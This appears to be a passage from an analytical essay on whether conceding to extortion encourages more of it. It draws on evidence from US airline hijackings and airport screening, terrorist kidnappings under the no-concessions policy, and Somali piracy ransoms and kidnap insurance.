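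The estimate for extortion also depends on very few cases. Judging by the table of annual counts, fewer than 40 attempts between 1970 and 1972 were not aimed at Cuba, and some of those were not for ransom. Because so few succeeded, reclassifying two or three hijackings could considerably change the estimate of two extra attempts per success. The estimate for transport hijackings is smaller but rests on more cases, so it is better evidence that imitation happened at all.

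### Capture, sentences and screening

For the years 1961 to 1976, Landes measured a hijacker's chance of being caught within a year, the chance of going to prison if caught, and the length of the sentence. He compared these with the number of hijackings in each quarter and with the number of days and flights between one hijacking and the next. Hijackings were significantly less common when any of the three measures was higher.

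The chance of capture averaged 45% from 1968 to 1972. Landes estimates that if it had been 80%, there would have been 68 to 78 fewer hijackings, a reduction of 55% to 63%.

He also considered whether hijacking was a worldwide fad that would have died out anyway. He measured the fad by the number of hijackings in other countries, and found that halving that number would have prevented only 19 to 23 American hijackings. American capture rates and sentences had no significant effect on hijackings abroad. If they had risen by coincidence as the fad faded, they should have appeared to reduce foreign hijackings too.

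Landes's measure of capture has a weakness, because it depended on what hijackers wanted, and American police could not arrest those who reached Havana. The authorities caught 15% of hijackers in 1968 and 60% in 1972, but part of that increase must have come from the shift towards ransoms. The greater risk did not end the wave by itself. From 1970 to 1972 the success rate fell from 65% to 29%, but there were still 25 to 28 attempts every year.

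The effect of sentences is harder to judge. The whole wave took place under a severe federal law, which since 1961 had punished air piracy with death or at least 20 years in prison, but courts applied it unevenly. On one day in June 1970, a judge in Miami gave a man 20 years for hijacking a private plane. Another judge in the same building gave two years to a man who had hijacked an Eastern airliner with 151 people on board, because prosecutors had charged him with a lesser offence. Sentences became much harsher from 1972, at about the same time as security improved.

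From January 5, 1973, airlines had to screen every passenger for weapons and search all hand luggage. Using the pattern up to 1972, Landes estimates that without required screening, and with the chance of capture still at its 1972 level, there would have been 41 to 60 more hijackings between 1973 and the autumn of 1976 (the upper figure is 67 in his summary), in addition to the 11 that took place. He attributes about 55% of the reduction to the risk of being caught before boarding, and the rest to the higher chance of capture once a hijacking had begun.

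The forecast assumes that would-be hijackers after 1972 would have behaved like those before. On the other hand, Landes used a capture rate of 81% for 1972, well above the 60% in his annual figures, and a lower rate would have raised the forecast. The exact number of prevented hijackings is therefore uncertain, but only a very large error would bring it close to zero.

### How the wave ended

The government could have required screening earlier. Koerner (2013), in *The Skies Belong to Us*, writes that airlines had enough influence in Washington to block any security measure that might inconvenience their customers. Airlines also had little financial reason to want screening. Landes puts its extra cost at $194 million by late 1976, or between $3.2 million and $9.3 million for each hijacking it prevented, while a diversion to Havana usually cost an airline a few thousand dollars. Since passengers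 bore most of the danger, the low cost of conceding probably helped to delay screening, which later made concessions unnecessary.

Some airlines had tried partial screening first. Eastern began testing it in February 1969, and by May 1970 hijackers had seized seven of its planes, none of them on screened flights. Screening may have deterred hijackers, or they may have chosen other flights. Screening everyone removed that choice within the United States. Hijackings in other countries also fell, from 174 in 1968–72 to 56 in the next four years, as airports abroad gradually introduced metal detectors, so they did not offset the US decline.

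In February 1973 the United States and Cuba agreed to return hijackers or put them on trial, and the US government stationed armed police at passenger checkpoints. Dugan and colleagues could not separate the effects of these steps from those of the metal detectors, because all three came within about a month. The three measures coincided with a fall of about 80% in the rate of attempted hijackings of flights from American airports. The estimated chance that an attempt would succeed fell from 30% to 5%.

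The agreement with Cuba probably mattered less than screening. By 1972 only a quarter of hijackers were going to Cuba, so Landes argues that about three quarters of the deterrence from a higher chance of capture had nothing to do with the agreement. By his figures, the agreement could account for only about a tenth of all the hijackings prevented. The true share may be somewhat larger, because the agreement also denied a refuge to hijackers who wanted money.

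Screening also made hijackers' threats less credible. Landes points out that once airports searched everyone, a passenger who claimed to have a bomb was probably bluffing. This made it safer for a crew to resist him, whereas a crew that refused in 1968 would have risked everyone's lives. Hijackers stopped because they could no longer count on getting a weapon on board or finding a safe place to land. The airlines had not become known for refusing demands before then.

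Hijackings later increased again, although screening was still in force. Dugan and colleagues count 20 hijackings of flights from American airports in 1980 and 21 in 1983. The 1973 measures are therefore a better explanation for the sudden end of the first wave than for the number of hijackings in later years.

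## Terrorist kidnappings and the policy of making no concessions

Unlike the airlines, the United States government has claimed since 1973 to have a reputation for refusing concessions, at least to terrorists who take hostages. If that reputation deters anyone, terrorists who want concessions should kidnap fewer Americans than they otherwise would.

### How the American policy arose

In September 1969, urban guerrillas in Rio de Janeiro kidnapped Charles Burke Elbrick, the American ambassador to Brazil, and demanded the release of 15 prisoners. The US government held that a host government had to protect foreign diplomats and do whatever was necessary to get them back. Brazil had already decided to free the prisoners. Jenkins recounts that Guatemala, the Dominican Republic, Haiti and Mexico also freed prisoners in exchange for American diplomats, with tacit American approval.

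In Brazil, the concessions grew: the government freed 40 prisoners in exchange for the German ambassador in June 1970 and 70 for the Swiss ambassador, who was kidnapped that December. Kidnapping diplomats also spread to other countries. In HSToday's *A 50-Year-Old Terrorist Innovation Is Still Creating Life or Death Dramas*, Jenkins counts 150 kidnappings and attempted kidnappings of diplomats in the 15 years after Elbrick's kidnapping. More than a third targeted Americans.

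Uruguay was the first government to resist such demands. In 1970 the Tupamaros kidnapped Dan Mitrione, an American police adviser, and demanded the release of 150 prisoners. Uruguay refused, and the Tupamaros killed Mitrione after ten days. Jenkins says that American officials, who are usually said to have backed the refusal, urged Uruguay to try everything, including a ransom, and considered paying one themselves under the guise of a reward for information. Their main concern was that Uruguay might leave the United States to deal with the kidnappers.

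In March 1973 Black September, a Palestinian armed group, took diplomats hostage at a reception in the Saudi embassy in Khartoum. Its demands included the release of Sirhan Sirhan, who had murdered Senator Robert Kennedy. When a reporter asked President Nixon about Sirhan, he replied that the US government would not give in to blackmail. The gunmen heard this on the radio and hours later killed two American diplomats and a Belgian. Nixon's answer about Sirhan became the general US policy on hostage demands.

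The policy of making no concessions was not based on a study of deterrence. Jenkins writes that its original purpose was to stop host governments from shirking their duty to protect foreigners. Officials later justified it as a deterrent, and later still as a way to keep money from terrorists. Jenkins thinks the decline of kidnappings in Latin America strengthened the belief that refusing worked, even though the decline was mostly due to the destruction of the groups responsible. A decline in embassy seizures also strengthened that belief, and it came as embassies were fortified and governments became more resistant to demands.

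### Declared policy and actual practice

The American policy binds only the government. Families and employers have always been able to negotiate privately, although officials warned at least two families of hostages held by Islamic State (ISIS) that they could be prosecuted for paying. In 2015 President Obama confirmed that the government would not prosecute families who paid ransoms.

The United States also exchanges prisoners of war, and it treated its 2014 trade of five Taliban detainees for Sergeant Bowe Bergdahl as one of these exchanges. The University of Wollongong essay *Four Myths About Ransoms*, which opposes the no-concessions policy, reports that jihadists often cite the trade as proof that Washington will make a deal under the right conditions.

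Britain has the same declared policy and bans insurers from reimbursing ransoms paid to terrorists. Denmark and the Netherlands refuse to pay ransoms themselves but do not stop families or employers from paying. France and Spain have implicitly acknowledged helping to arrange payments, according to Boston University's *To Pay or Not Pay Terrorist Hostage Takers*. A New York Times investigation in 2014 found that European governments, most of which denied paying, had helped al-Qaeda and its affiliates earn at least $125 million from kidnappings since 2008.

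After a failed attempt in 2010 to rescue Michel Germaneau, an aid worker held by al-Qaeda's North African branch, French President Sarkozy promised fewer ransoms and more rescues. New America reports that France still paid ransom to ISIS in 2014.

### Did concessions lead to more kidnappings?

In 2012 David Cohen, a senior US Treasury official, said kidnappers seemed to prefer not to take Americans or Britons, almost certainly because they knew they would get no ransom. Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, tested this idea on political kidnappings around the world from 1978 to 2013.

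The comparison covered three cohorts of countries: the United States and Britain; the European Union without Britain; and a group labelled the "Concessionaires", made up of Austria, Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland. Eight of the ten Concessionaires are also EU members, so the results for the second and third cohorts are largely based on the same cases. The table shows how often kidnappers obtained a concession, using figures reported by Jenkins.

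| Hostages' nationality | Cases with a concession, 1978–2000 | Cases with a concession, 2001–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 23.1% | 10.7% |
| Britain | 10.9% | 10.4% |
| EU without Britain | 18.8% | 21.1% |
| Concessionaires | 20.2% | 23.8% |

Before 2001, kidnappers of Americans won concessions slightly more often than kidnappers of citizens of the Concessionaires. Jenkins suggests that other governments made some of these concessions and that the Reagan administration's secret arms deals account for others. After 2001, the rate of concessions for Americans fell by more than half. Even among the Concessionaires, fewer than one in four cases ended in a concession.

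Brandt and his colleagues then estimated how concessions affected the number of later kidnappings, using a Bayesian Poisson changepoint model. A Poisson model describes events that happen at random around some average rate. In a simple version, the expected number of kidnappings in month t is

λ(t) = exp(a + bS(t))

where S(t) measures the kidnappers' recent successes in negotiation and b measures the effect of those successes. If S rises by one unit, the expected number is multiplied by e^b. An increase of 87%, for example, would turn an average of two kidnappings a month into 3.7.

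The values of a and b are unlikely to stay the same for 35 years, because wars begin and armed groups form and collapse. A changepoint model allows the values to jump at certain dates and estimates those dates from the data. Without such jumps, a lasting rise in kidnapping caused by a new war could be mistaken for the effect of concessions made at about the same time. The model is Bayesian because it starts with a range of possible dates and effects and uses the data to calculate how likely each one is.

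"Negotiation success" here means that the kidnappers obtained a concession, whether or not the hostage came home. A government other than the hostage's own may have made the concession.

Brandt and colleagues estimate that negotiation successes led to 64% to 87% more kidnappings from 2001 to 2013, depending on the cohort, with the highest estimate for the United States and Britain. For the whole period from 1978, the range is 26% to 57%. Jenkins also reports increases of 80% for the EU after 2006 and 72% for the Concessionaires after 2008.

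The 87% figure comes from the cohort that conceded least. It estimates how much concessions would have raised the kidnapping rate for Americans and Britons, and does not compare them with the French or the Germans. *Study says paying terrorist kidnappers doesn't pay off* (Horner, 2016), a press release from the researchers' university, misreads the figure when it says that countries that negotiated faced up to 87% more kidnappings than countries that did not pay.

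Sandler puts it more simply in the same release, saying that terrorists take roughly one more hostage for every one a country gets back by giving in. At the recent American concession rate of 10.7%, the sum used earlier for hijackings gives a total of 1.12 kidnappings for each one that would have happened anyway. At the Concessionaires' rate of 23.8%, it gives 1.31. The United States would therefore have had about 17% more kidnappings if it had conceded as often as the Concessionaires did. That is far below 87% because even the Concessionaires gave in in only a minority of cases.

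### Can the estimate be causal?

The successes came before the additional kidnappings, which is consistent with a causal effect. But, as with the hijackings, a long period of frequent kidnappings could produce the same pattern without any imitation. Changepoints help account for sudden shifts in the rate but are less useful for a gradual rise.

Geography could have a similar effect. Jenkins points out that al-Qaeda groups in former French North Africa carried out some of the kidnappings after 2001, and continental Europeans were easier to find there than Americans or Britons. If such a group grew stronger, it could seize more Europeans and bargain harder for them.

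A changepoint model has no outside source of variation. A more convincing test would use a change in kidnappers' expectations that neither they nor their victims had caused. *Captivating News in Colombia* (2020) looks for such a change for FARC, a Colombian guerrilla army, in the early 2000s. Its hypothesis is that news coverage of a proposed prisoner exchange made FARC expect a deal and changed its kidnapping decisions. Kidnappings can also generate such news, so the study uses disasters in other countries, which FARC could not have caused, as an outside source of variation.

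The estimates by Brandt and his colleagues are therefore reasonable evidence that concessions encourage kidnapping, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Brandt and his colleagues also found that killing terrorists generally did not reduce kidnappings, which they attribute to the dominance of religious fundamentalist groups. This finding does not necessarily contradict Jenkins's view that destroying kidnapping groups matters most, because a group can lose many members and still survive.

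### Why Americans were often taken

The Global Terrorism Database, a record of attacks kept at the University of Maryland, lists 356 Americans, 149 Britons, 143 French citizens and 108 Germans kidnapped between 1970 and 2016. The United States and Britain, which have the firmest declared policies of refusing concessions, have the most victims on this list. Jenkins sees no correlation between a country's policy and how often kidnappers took its citizens.

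The American total fell from 118 in the 1990s to 48 in the following decade. Washington was conceding less in the second decade, which may have contributed, but a change in Colombian crime could have produced much of the fall. Kidnappings in Colombia dominated the figures for the 1990s, and most Latin American cases in that decade were for cash.

New America collected 1,185 cases of Westerners taken hostage by terrorists, militants and pirates between 2001 and 2016. The table shows New America's counts for four countries alongside release rates for hostages of jihadist groups. The release rates come from *Held Hostage* (Loertscher and Milton, 2015), a study from the US Military Academy at West Point.

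| Nationality | Hostages taken, 2001–16 | Share released by jihadist groups, 2001–15 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 225 | 16% |
| Italy | 148 | 81% |
| France | 143 | 69% |
| Britain | 137 | 24% |

New America concludes that there is no clear evidence that refusing concessions has made Americans less likely to be kidnapped. Sandler accepts that Americans are the leading target, but argues that terrorists will always want them for publicity and would kidnap even more if Washington paid.

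Kidnappers took 225 Americans and 143 French citizens. The raw counts cannot settle this, because they do not show how many people of each nationality were in danger. If three times as many Americans as French citizens had been in the places where these kidnappings happened, an American's risk would have been about half that of a French person. If the two populations had been the same size, an American's risk would have been more than 50% higher. Good figures on how many people of each nationality were in Syria or Mali, and when, would be more useful than a longer list of hostages.

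A few large incidents can also distort the counts. In Loertscher and Milton's data, two incidents account for 77 Turkish hostages, and one in Niger accounts for 22 Italians.

Both sides could be partly right if kidnappers do not choose victims by nationality. Loertscher and Milton found that kidnappings of citizens of the main target countries mostly rose along with jihadist kidnappings in general. France has a reputation for paying ransoms, but kidnappings of its citizens did not noticeably increase beyond this trend. They conclude that kidnappers often seize whoever they can, and that nationality affects what happens afterwards. *Four Myths About Ransoms* reports that ISIS made no ransom demands for 17 hostages in Syria until many months after capturing them.

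A kidnapper who can tell only that his captive is a Westerner has to guess whether he has caught a German or an American, so a German ransom raises the expected value of both. Concessions would increase kidnapping, as Brandt and his colleagues say, but the increase would fall on Americans too, and a comparison between nationalities would show little. Like the firms in the earlier example that attackers could not tell apart, the United States would bear all the harm from refusing concessions but share the benefit with every other Western country.

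This suggests that refusal would deter more if most Western governments practised it together. It would still not deter kidnappers who have no demands. *Beyond Ransom and Political Concessions?* (Liu and Eisner, 2024) criticizes the usual focus on ransom and concessions because it cannot explain the vast number of kidnappings in which the kidnappers never make a negotiating demand.

### Evidence from 125 countries

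*Negotiating with terrorists* (Arin, Feess and Reich, 2011) examines hostage incidents by country and avoids the problem of comparing Americans with Europeans. It covers 1,448 kidnappings, hijackings and sieges in 125 countries between 1978 and 2005. Authorities negotiated in about 33% of these incidents, and the terrorists got at least part of what they demanded in 16%. The paper combines the number of incidents, deaths and hostages into a yearly index for each country.

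A 1% increase in the share of incidents in which authorities negotiated was associated with a 0.72% increase in the index, compared with 0.37% for the share that ended in a concession. From this difference, the researchers inferred that failed negotiations are even worse than successful ones.

The difference does not support that conclusion, because concessions were only half as common as negotiations, so a 1% increase in concessions is a smaller absolute change. In the underlying estimates, going from negotiating in no incidents to negotiating in all of them raises the index by 0.98 points, nearly the same as the 1.04 points for concessions. When the researchers put both measures in one model, only negotiation mattered, but the two overlap so much that their effects are hard to separate.

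They tried to address reverse causation by using earlier negotiation rates instead of current ones. They also found no sign that terrorists switched to bombings and other attacks when their demands were refused. In monthly data, concessions were followed by more hostage-taking in Iraq and Colombia but less in Lebanon.

The published version, *Negotiating with Terrorists* (Arin, Feess and colleagues, 2019), instead found that moderate rates of successful negotiation increased later terrorism, while higher rates tended to reduce it. The turning point was around 20%, close to the rates at which the European countries conceded.

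The finding may partly reflect the small number of incidents in most countries. If the researchers calculated success rates by country and year, as they had in 2011, a country needed at least six incidents in a year to have a "moderate" rate, above zero but below 20%, because one success in five is already 20%. In the 2011 data, countries that had any incidents averaged only 2.4 a year. Moderate rates would therefore occur only in countries with unusually many incidents, and violence tends to persist in such places. The threshold is weak support for the idea that governments would be safer if they conceded more often.

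### Keeping money from armed groups

A policy of refusing to pay ransoms may leave an armed group with less money even if it doesn't deter any kidnappings. The kidnappers don't need to have heard of the policy for this to happen, as long as nobody else pays the ransom.

Ransoms matter more to some groups than to others. *Four Myths About Ransoms* cites reports that ISIS raised about $45 million from ransoms and earned $3 million a day from oil, so the ransoms were worth about 15 days of oil sales. Ransoms have mattered much more to JNIM, al-Qaeda's affiliate in the Sahel region of West Africa. Insight Monitor's *JNIM's $50 Million Windfall* very roughly estimates the group's revenue at $100 million a year and says that JNIM received about $40 million in 2020 for one French and two Italian hostages.

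Tim Lohse and Andreas Nyga (2025) examined whether such payments led to more violence. They compared attacks by JNIM with attacks by ISGS, an ISIS affiliate in the same region, between 2017 and 2023. They used difference-in-differences, which compares how two groups change over the same period. If, for example, JNIM's attacks rose from 100 in the 90 days before a ransom to 140 in the 90 days after, while ISGS's rose from 50 to 60, they would attribute the difference between the two increases, 30 attacks, to the ransom.

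The terrorist-financing specialist Jessica Davis summarizes their results in Insight Threat Intelligence's *How Much Bang for the Buck?*. JNIM's attacks briefly increased in number or intensity after two payments, but payments did not always have this effect. The comparison group is an improvement on an earlier study by Davis and Alex Wilner, which used only basic descriptive statistics.

The comparison is valid only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the ransom. If ISGS lost fighters or territory in those months, JNIM would seem to have become more active by comparison, even if it had spent none of the money. Davis also notes that other sources of money and unexpected events are hard to control for. The study shows that a ransom can plausibly pay for attacks soon afterwards. With so few payments, it gives no reliable estimate of how many, and its 90-day window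 would miss attacks paid for with money that a group saved for later.

Western governments have less and less control over ransom money. ADF Magazine's *Report Shows Evolving Trend in Sahelian Kidnappings* (2026) describes research by Alexander Laskaris and Olivier Walther, who used conflict records from 17 West African countries. They found that armed groups in the Sahel, which once relied more on foreign hostages, have increasingly turned to kidnapping local civilians for ransom. The Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime, a research organisation, adds that JNIM uses kidnapping mainly to gather intelligence, recruit by force, and punish or intimidate people. Western policies on concessions can do little about either kind of kidnapping.

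Kidnapping foreigners can still bring in large ransoms. In September 2025 JNIM kidnapped a 78-year-old member of Dubai's ruling family from his farm in Mali. According to news reports cited in ADF Magazine's *JNIM Targets Wealthy Foreigners for Ransoms* (2025), the United Arab Emirates paid more than $20 million for him, though some earlier reports said more than $50 million. Even a complete Western refusal to pay ransoms would not have prevented this payment.

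*Four Myths About Ransoms* argues that payments just large enough to cover the cost of capturing and guarding a hostage need not strengthen a group or encourage it to kidnap again. In terms of the attacker's inequality, such a payment would leave no profit. But a kidnapper who learns that a government will pay something has good reason to hold out for more. The three European hostages in 2020 cost an average of more than $13 million each.

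### The cost in hostages' lives

In March 2013 kidnappers in Syria seized two aid workers travelling together, David Haines from Britain and Federico Motka from Italy. The same group held them in the same prison. Motka went free in May 2014, and ISIS beheaded Haines four months later. ISIS released 14 of the 16 continental Europeans it held in Syria, according to New America. It murdered three of the four Americans it held there, and the fourth died in captivity.

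Loertscher and Milton found the same pattern across jihadist groups, which killed 47% of their American hostages and 12% of hostages from other Western countries. Jenkins puts the figure for Britons at 32%.

He thinks the refusal to pay explains only part of this gap, because jihadists were also intensely hostile to the United States. Britain had fought in Iraq and Afghanistan too. But Loertscher and Milton point out that jihadists viewed France similarly and still released most of their French hostages, so the policy probably explains a good part of the difference.

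Other countries' willingness to pay may explain some of the gap. A group that holds hostages of several nationalities can kill one whose government won't pay, to frighten the governments that might. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American research institute, says that hostages from non-paying countries are likely to be murdered when captured alongside others, and gives the example of Edwin Dyer, a Briton killed in 2009. If every government refused, killing a hostage for this reason would gain nothing, so the present death rate for Americans could overstate the danger they would then face.

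The alternatives to paying are also dangerous. New America found that 20% of attempts to rescue hostages from jihadists ended in the hostage's death. Pierre Korkie, a South African held by al-Qaeda in Yemen, died in a 2014 American raid hours before his captors were due to free him for a ransom of $200,000. Of the 16 French hostages who died in New America's data, 12 died after the 2010 rescue attempt that began France's tougher policy. France was paying less and attempting more raids at the same time, so these deaths cannot show which change was more harmful.

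A rough calculation shows when refusing concessions would save hostages' lives overall. Suppose that jihadists kidnap 100 Americans under the present policy and kill 47. Suppose also that concessions would increase kidnappings by 87%, the highest estimate by Brandt and his colleagues, bringing the number of captives to 187.

| Death rate if the United States made concessions | Hostages killed out of 187 |
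|---|---|
| 47% (no improvement) | 88 |
| 25% | 47 |
| 12% (as for other Westerners) | 22 |

Conceding would save hostages' lives if it brought the American death rate below about 25%. The no-concessions policy would have to cause more than about three fifths of the gap in death rates between Americans and other Westerners for that to happen. With the 17% increase calculated earlier, there would be 117 captives, and conceding would save lives if the death rate fell below about 40%.

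Refusing to pay ransoms probably leads to more deaths among American hostages than it prevents, unless jihadists kill Americans mainly out of hostility. But this comparison leaves out the suffering of the additional people who would be kidnapped if ransoms were paid, and the deaths in attacks that the ransoms would fund.

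## Somali piracy and insured ransom negotiation

Owners of ships seized by Somali pirates nearly always paid a ransom, whereas governments argue about whether to pay terrorists at all. The piracy cases differed in how much the owner paid and how long he took. If would-be pirates decide whether to attack based on the profit from the last hijacking, a small ransom paid after long bargaining should encourage fewer attacks than a large one paid quickly.

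The World Bank's *Pirate Trails*, a joint study with Interpol and the UN Office on Drugs and Crime, counts 179 hijackings off the Horn of Africa between April 2005 and December 2012. It estimates that pirates collected between $339 million and $413 million in ransoms over the same period.

### From capture to release

A group of financiers typically put up about $30,000 for an expedition with two small boats. If the crew captured a ship, they took it to the Somali coast, where a separate militia guarded it. The pirates' negotiator, who spoke English and earned $10,000 to $20,000 per case, inspected the ship to work out how much to demand.

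London law firms acting for shipowners could start work within 30 minutes of a hijacking. They contacted the crew's families and checked that a payment would be legal, and some also negotiated the ransom. An owner's ordinary hull insurance or war-risk policy might cover piracy. Owners could also buy separate kidnap and ransom insurance for the crew's release, often to get a higher limit on ransom payments.

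Once the two sides had agreed, sometimes in a signed contract, a light aircraft dropped the cash by parachute. The pirates counted it, checked it for forgeries with machines, and left the ship. According to the World Bank, each member of the boarding party received $30,000 to $75,000, and the financiers usually took 30% of the ransom. Local traders collected what the pirates owed them for food and khat, a leaf chewed as a stimulant. Some gangs fined members $5,000 and dismissed them for mistreating the captive crew.

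Pirates captured the Polar in October 2010 and held it for ten months. The owner paid a $7.7 million ransom, which the ship's kidnap and war-risk insurers later refunded, according to *Ransom payments and piracy* by the law firm Kennedys.

The table gives the World Bank's figures for average ransoms and, from 2008, for successful hijackings.

| Year | Average ransom | Ships hijacked |
|---|---|---|
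| 2005 | $0.39 million | – |
| 2006 | $0.13 million | – |
| 2007 | $1.18 million | – |
| 2008 | $1.44 million | 42 |
| 2009 | $2.20 million | 48 |
| 2010 | $3.67 million | 50 |
| 2011 | $5.04 million | 31 |
| 2012 | $4.04 million | 15 |

Captivity also became longer. Maritime Professional's *Financial Aspects of Piracy Explained* (2013) gives an average of three months for ships released in 2008 and 13 months for those released in 2012.

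### Why insurers want slow, small ransoms

In *Held to Ransom* (2019), Anja Shortland, a political economist at King's College London, argues that kidnap insurers limit the crime by controlling how victims pay. She explains that this insurance is profitable only if kidnappings are rare and hostages come home safely and cheaply. Insurers therefore want a ransom large enough to free the hostage but too small to attract new kidnappers. A single family or firm has less reason to hold out for a lower ransom, because most of the harm from overpaying falls on future victims.

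In Selten's model, the kidnapper knows how much the family would lose if the hostage died, but real kidnappers have to find out how much they can get, mostly by making threats and watching how the offers change. The insurer's negotiator tries to control what they learn.

The negotiator first confirms that the caller has a living hostage. If the kidnappers don't know how rich the other side is, the negotiator lets a relatively poor party do the talking, such as the family or a struggling subsidiary of the hostage's employer. The kidnappers then make threats, called squeezes, to get more money. The negotiator changes the subject and never rewards a threat with a better offer. Shortland reports that people in the trade call the whole process "wringing the towel dry". It ends when the extra money the kidnappers can expect no longer covers the cost of holding the hostage.

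Suppose that guarding a hostage costs $20,000 a week. The family offers $100,000 in the first week, $150,000 in the second and $175,000 in the third. Each increase is half the previous one, so the kidnappers can expect only $12,500 more for a fourth week that would cost them $20,000, and they do better to settle for $175,000. Now suppose that the family panics after a threat in the second week and raises its offer from $100,000 to $400,000, hoping to end the case quickly. The kidnappers have learned that one threat can be worth $300,000. If a second threat worked as well, they could hold the hostage for another 15 weeks and still break even, so they now have a reason to prolong the case and make worse threats.

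Insurers use several measures to keep clients from overpaying. They keep the policy secret from the insured employees, so a hostage cannot reveal it. They reimburse a ransom only after the client has paid it, so the client must first raise the cash and can truthfully say that this is difficult. They also provide experienced negotiators at no extra charge.

An insurer could still win customers by settling faster than its rivals and leaving them to deal with the higher demands that followed. In *Kidnapping for ransom works like a market* (Good Authority, 2016), Shortland explains that the industry prevents this through Lloyd's of London, an insurance market where about 20 firms compete to sell kidnap insurance and where all policies sold elsewhere are reinsured. Ransoms vary too much for anyone to prove in court that a firm had overpaid, but Lloyd's can exclude a firm that ignores the agreed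 procedure. An excluded firm would lack the confidential information it needs to price its policies.

Shortland reports that about 98% of insured victims of criminal kidnapping come home safely and that most cases cost thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. For many years, pirates in the Niger Delta released hostages within a week for around $10,000.

### Did slow bargaining keep Somali ransoms down?

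The average Somali ransom more than quadrupled between 2007 and 2011, so insurers did not keep the price stable. Shortland blames a few very large early ransoms for the boom in piracy. The rise in the average is consistent with this, but she offers Somalia as an illustration and does not test the claim. Ransoms would also have risen if pirates had captured more valuable ships, or if money from earlier ransoms had let them hold out longer. A proper test would check whether demands in other cases jumped after news of a record payment.

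Such news certainly reached other pirates. In *The Economic Cost of Somali Piracy, 2012*, a report for the research project Oceans Beyond Piracy, Bellish (2013) notes that owners and insurers tried to keep ransoms secret, while pirates liked to boast about them. The published figures come mostly from the pirates, so they may be too high. If other pirates believed them, exaggerated figures would have raised expectations as much as true ones.

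Bellish lists eight ransoms paid in 2012:

| Ship | Days held | Ransom |
|---|---|---|
| Leila | 56 | $0.25 million |
| Fairchem Bogey | 114 | $8 million |
| Enrico Ievoli | 118 | $9 million |
| Liquid Velvet | 218 | $4 million |
| Free Goddess | 247 | $5.7 million |
| Olib G | 487 | $3 million |
| Albedo | 614 | $1.2 million |
| Orna | 674 | $0.6 million |

Apart from the Leila, the ships that pirates held longest brought in the least money. Bellish says these cases generally involved poorer owners, who may not have had enough insurance. An owner with little money would take longer to raise a ransom and would pay a smaller one even if delay had no effect on the price, so this pattern doesn't show that holding out lowers ransoms.

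Pirates held the eight ships on the list for an average of 316 days, compared with 178 days for ships released in 2011. They had held three of the eight since 2010, and without those three the average falls to 151 days. Much of the apparent slowdown may therefore have come from a backlog of difficult cases.

Better evidence comes from the Barbary pirates. *Pirates of the Mediterranean* (Ambrus, Chaney and Salitskiy, 2018) examines thousands of captives ransomed from them between 1575 and 1692, and finds that longer delays led to smaller ransoms. It uses differences in delay that were plausibly unrelated to how much anyone was willing to pay for a captive, so the result should not simply reflect poorer payers taking longer and paying less. Much of the effect came from signalling. Desperate payers find it hard to wait, so a payer who does wait convinces the captor that he won't pay much more.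 This supports the insurers' method of bargaining, but it doesn't establish whether smaller ransoms also led to fewer captures.

In Somalia, bargaining did not achieve Shortland's aim of eliminating kidnappers' profits. The average ransom in 2011 was $5.04 million. The financiers' 30% share was about $1.5 million, or 50 times the cost of an expedition, so they would have broken even if one expedition in 50 had produced a ransom. About one reported attack in eight succeeded that year. If expeditions succeeded at the same rate, the financiers would have broken even at an average ransom of $800,000, less than a sixth of the actual level.

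Slow bargaining also harms the hostages, so, like a refusal to pay, it protects future victims at the expense of present ones. The International Chamber of Commerce's *Human cost of Somali piracy updated report released* reports that pirates held at least 1,206 people captive during 2011 and that hostages often suffered systematic abuse. The ransom for the Orna freed only 13 of its 19 crew, after almost two years.

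### Does insurance sustain the crime?

Critics object that insurance increases what victims can pay, and in the models described earlier, limiting a family's ability to pay makes kidnapping less frequent. An insured owner also has less reason to avoid dangerous waters or bargain hard, because the insurer will bear the cost. If the owners who paid $8 million or $9 million within four months were well insured, as Bellish's explanation suggests, their cases support the objection.

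Shortland replies that people whose relatives or employees are in danger will pay with or without insurance, and that those without it are more likely to panic and overpay. Insurers can also demand precautions before an attack. *Insurance as Crime Governance*, which Shortland wrote with two researchers at RUSI, a British defence institute, compares kidnap insurance with ransomware insurance. Kidnap insurers took control of negotiations and kept ransoms down, while cyber insurers had not agreed on how best to negotiate or found a way to reduce ransoms. This suggests that insurance encourages extortion only when insurers pay without controlling the negotiations.

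This reply is plausible, but much of the evidence for it comes from people in the business. RUSI tested its argument at a workshop of 25 specialists, including underwriters, brokers and negotiators. The 98% survival rate shows that insured hostages usually come home, but it is weak evidence on whether insurance leads to more or fewer kidnappings. To find that out, researchers would need to compare similar places or industries with and without insurance.

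The insurers' control also has limits. Conversable Economist's *The Economics of Kidnap Insurance* (2017) points out that large payments for uninsured victims, sometimes by governments, make it harder to keep other ransoms low. At sea, even insured owners seem to have had a lot of freedom, as the law firms told the World Bank's researchers that the owner usually controlled the discussion about the ransom.

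When the kidnappers belong to a banned terrorist group, the law prevents insurers from helping to pay the ransom. Shortland and Keatinge, in *Closing the Gap*, argue that this has made kidnapping more profitable for such groups, because governments negotiate instead and are worse at it. The ransoms JNIM received for its European hostages in 2020 were far larger than a typical criminal ransom. But governments can also afford to pay more than most families, so poor negotiating does not explain the whole difference.

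### Why hijackings collapsed after 2011

Somali piracy declined without any ban on ransoms and while they were still very large. Pirates hijacked far fewer ships in 2011 than in 2010, and fewer still in 2012, when the average ransom was about $4 million. Their income peaked in 2011, at over $151 million, because they had begun the year with 28 captured ships still to ransom. Shipowners could still pay legally in most countries, although the United States had imposed sanctions on two pirate leaders in 2010 and owners feared a wider ban.

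Pirates also attempted fewer attacks after 2011. C4ADS (2013), an American research organisation, puts the peak at 243 reported incidents in that year. Bellish counts unsuccessful attempts separately and finds that they fell from 189 in 2011 to 62 in 2012.

Armed guards are the explanation that best fits the timing. Bellish estimates that about 30% of ships in the region carried them in 2011 and at least 50% in 2012. Insurers encouraged this by charging guarded ships lower premiums. Guards could also deter attacks on unguarded ships if pirates could not tell from a distance which ships had them. Shipping companies spent between $1.15 billion and $1.53 billion on guards in 2012, at least 36 times the $31.75 million they paid in ransoms.

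The share of reported attacks that succeeded rose from 13% in 2011 to 24% in 2012, which seems to contradict this explanation, since better-defended ships should have made success rarer. Bellish thinks the share rose mainly because crews reported a smaller share of failed attacks. Pirates may also have learned to avoid guarded ships, which would have reduced the number of attacks but raised their success rate.

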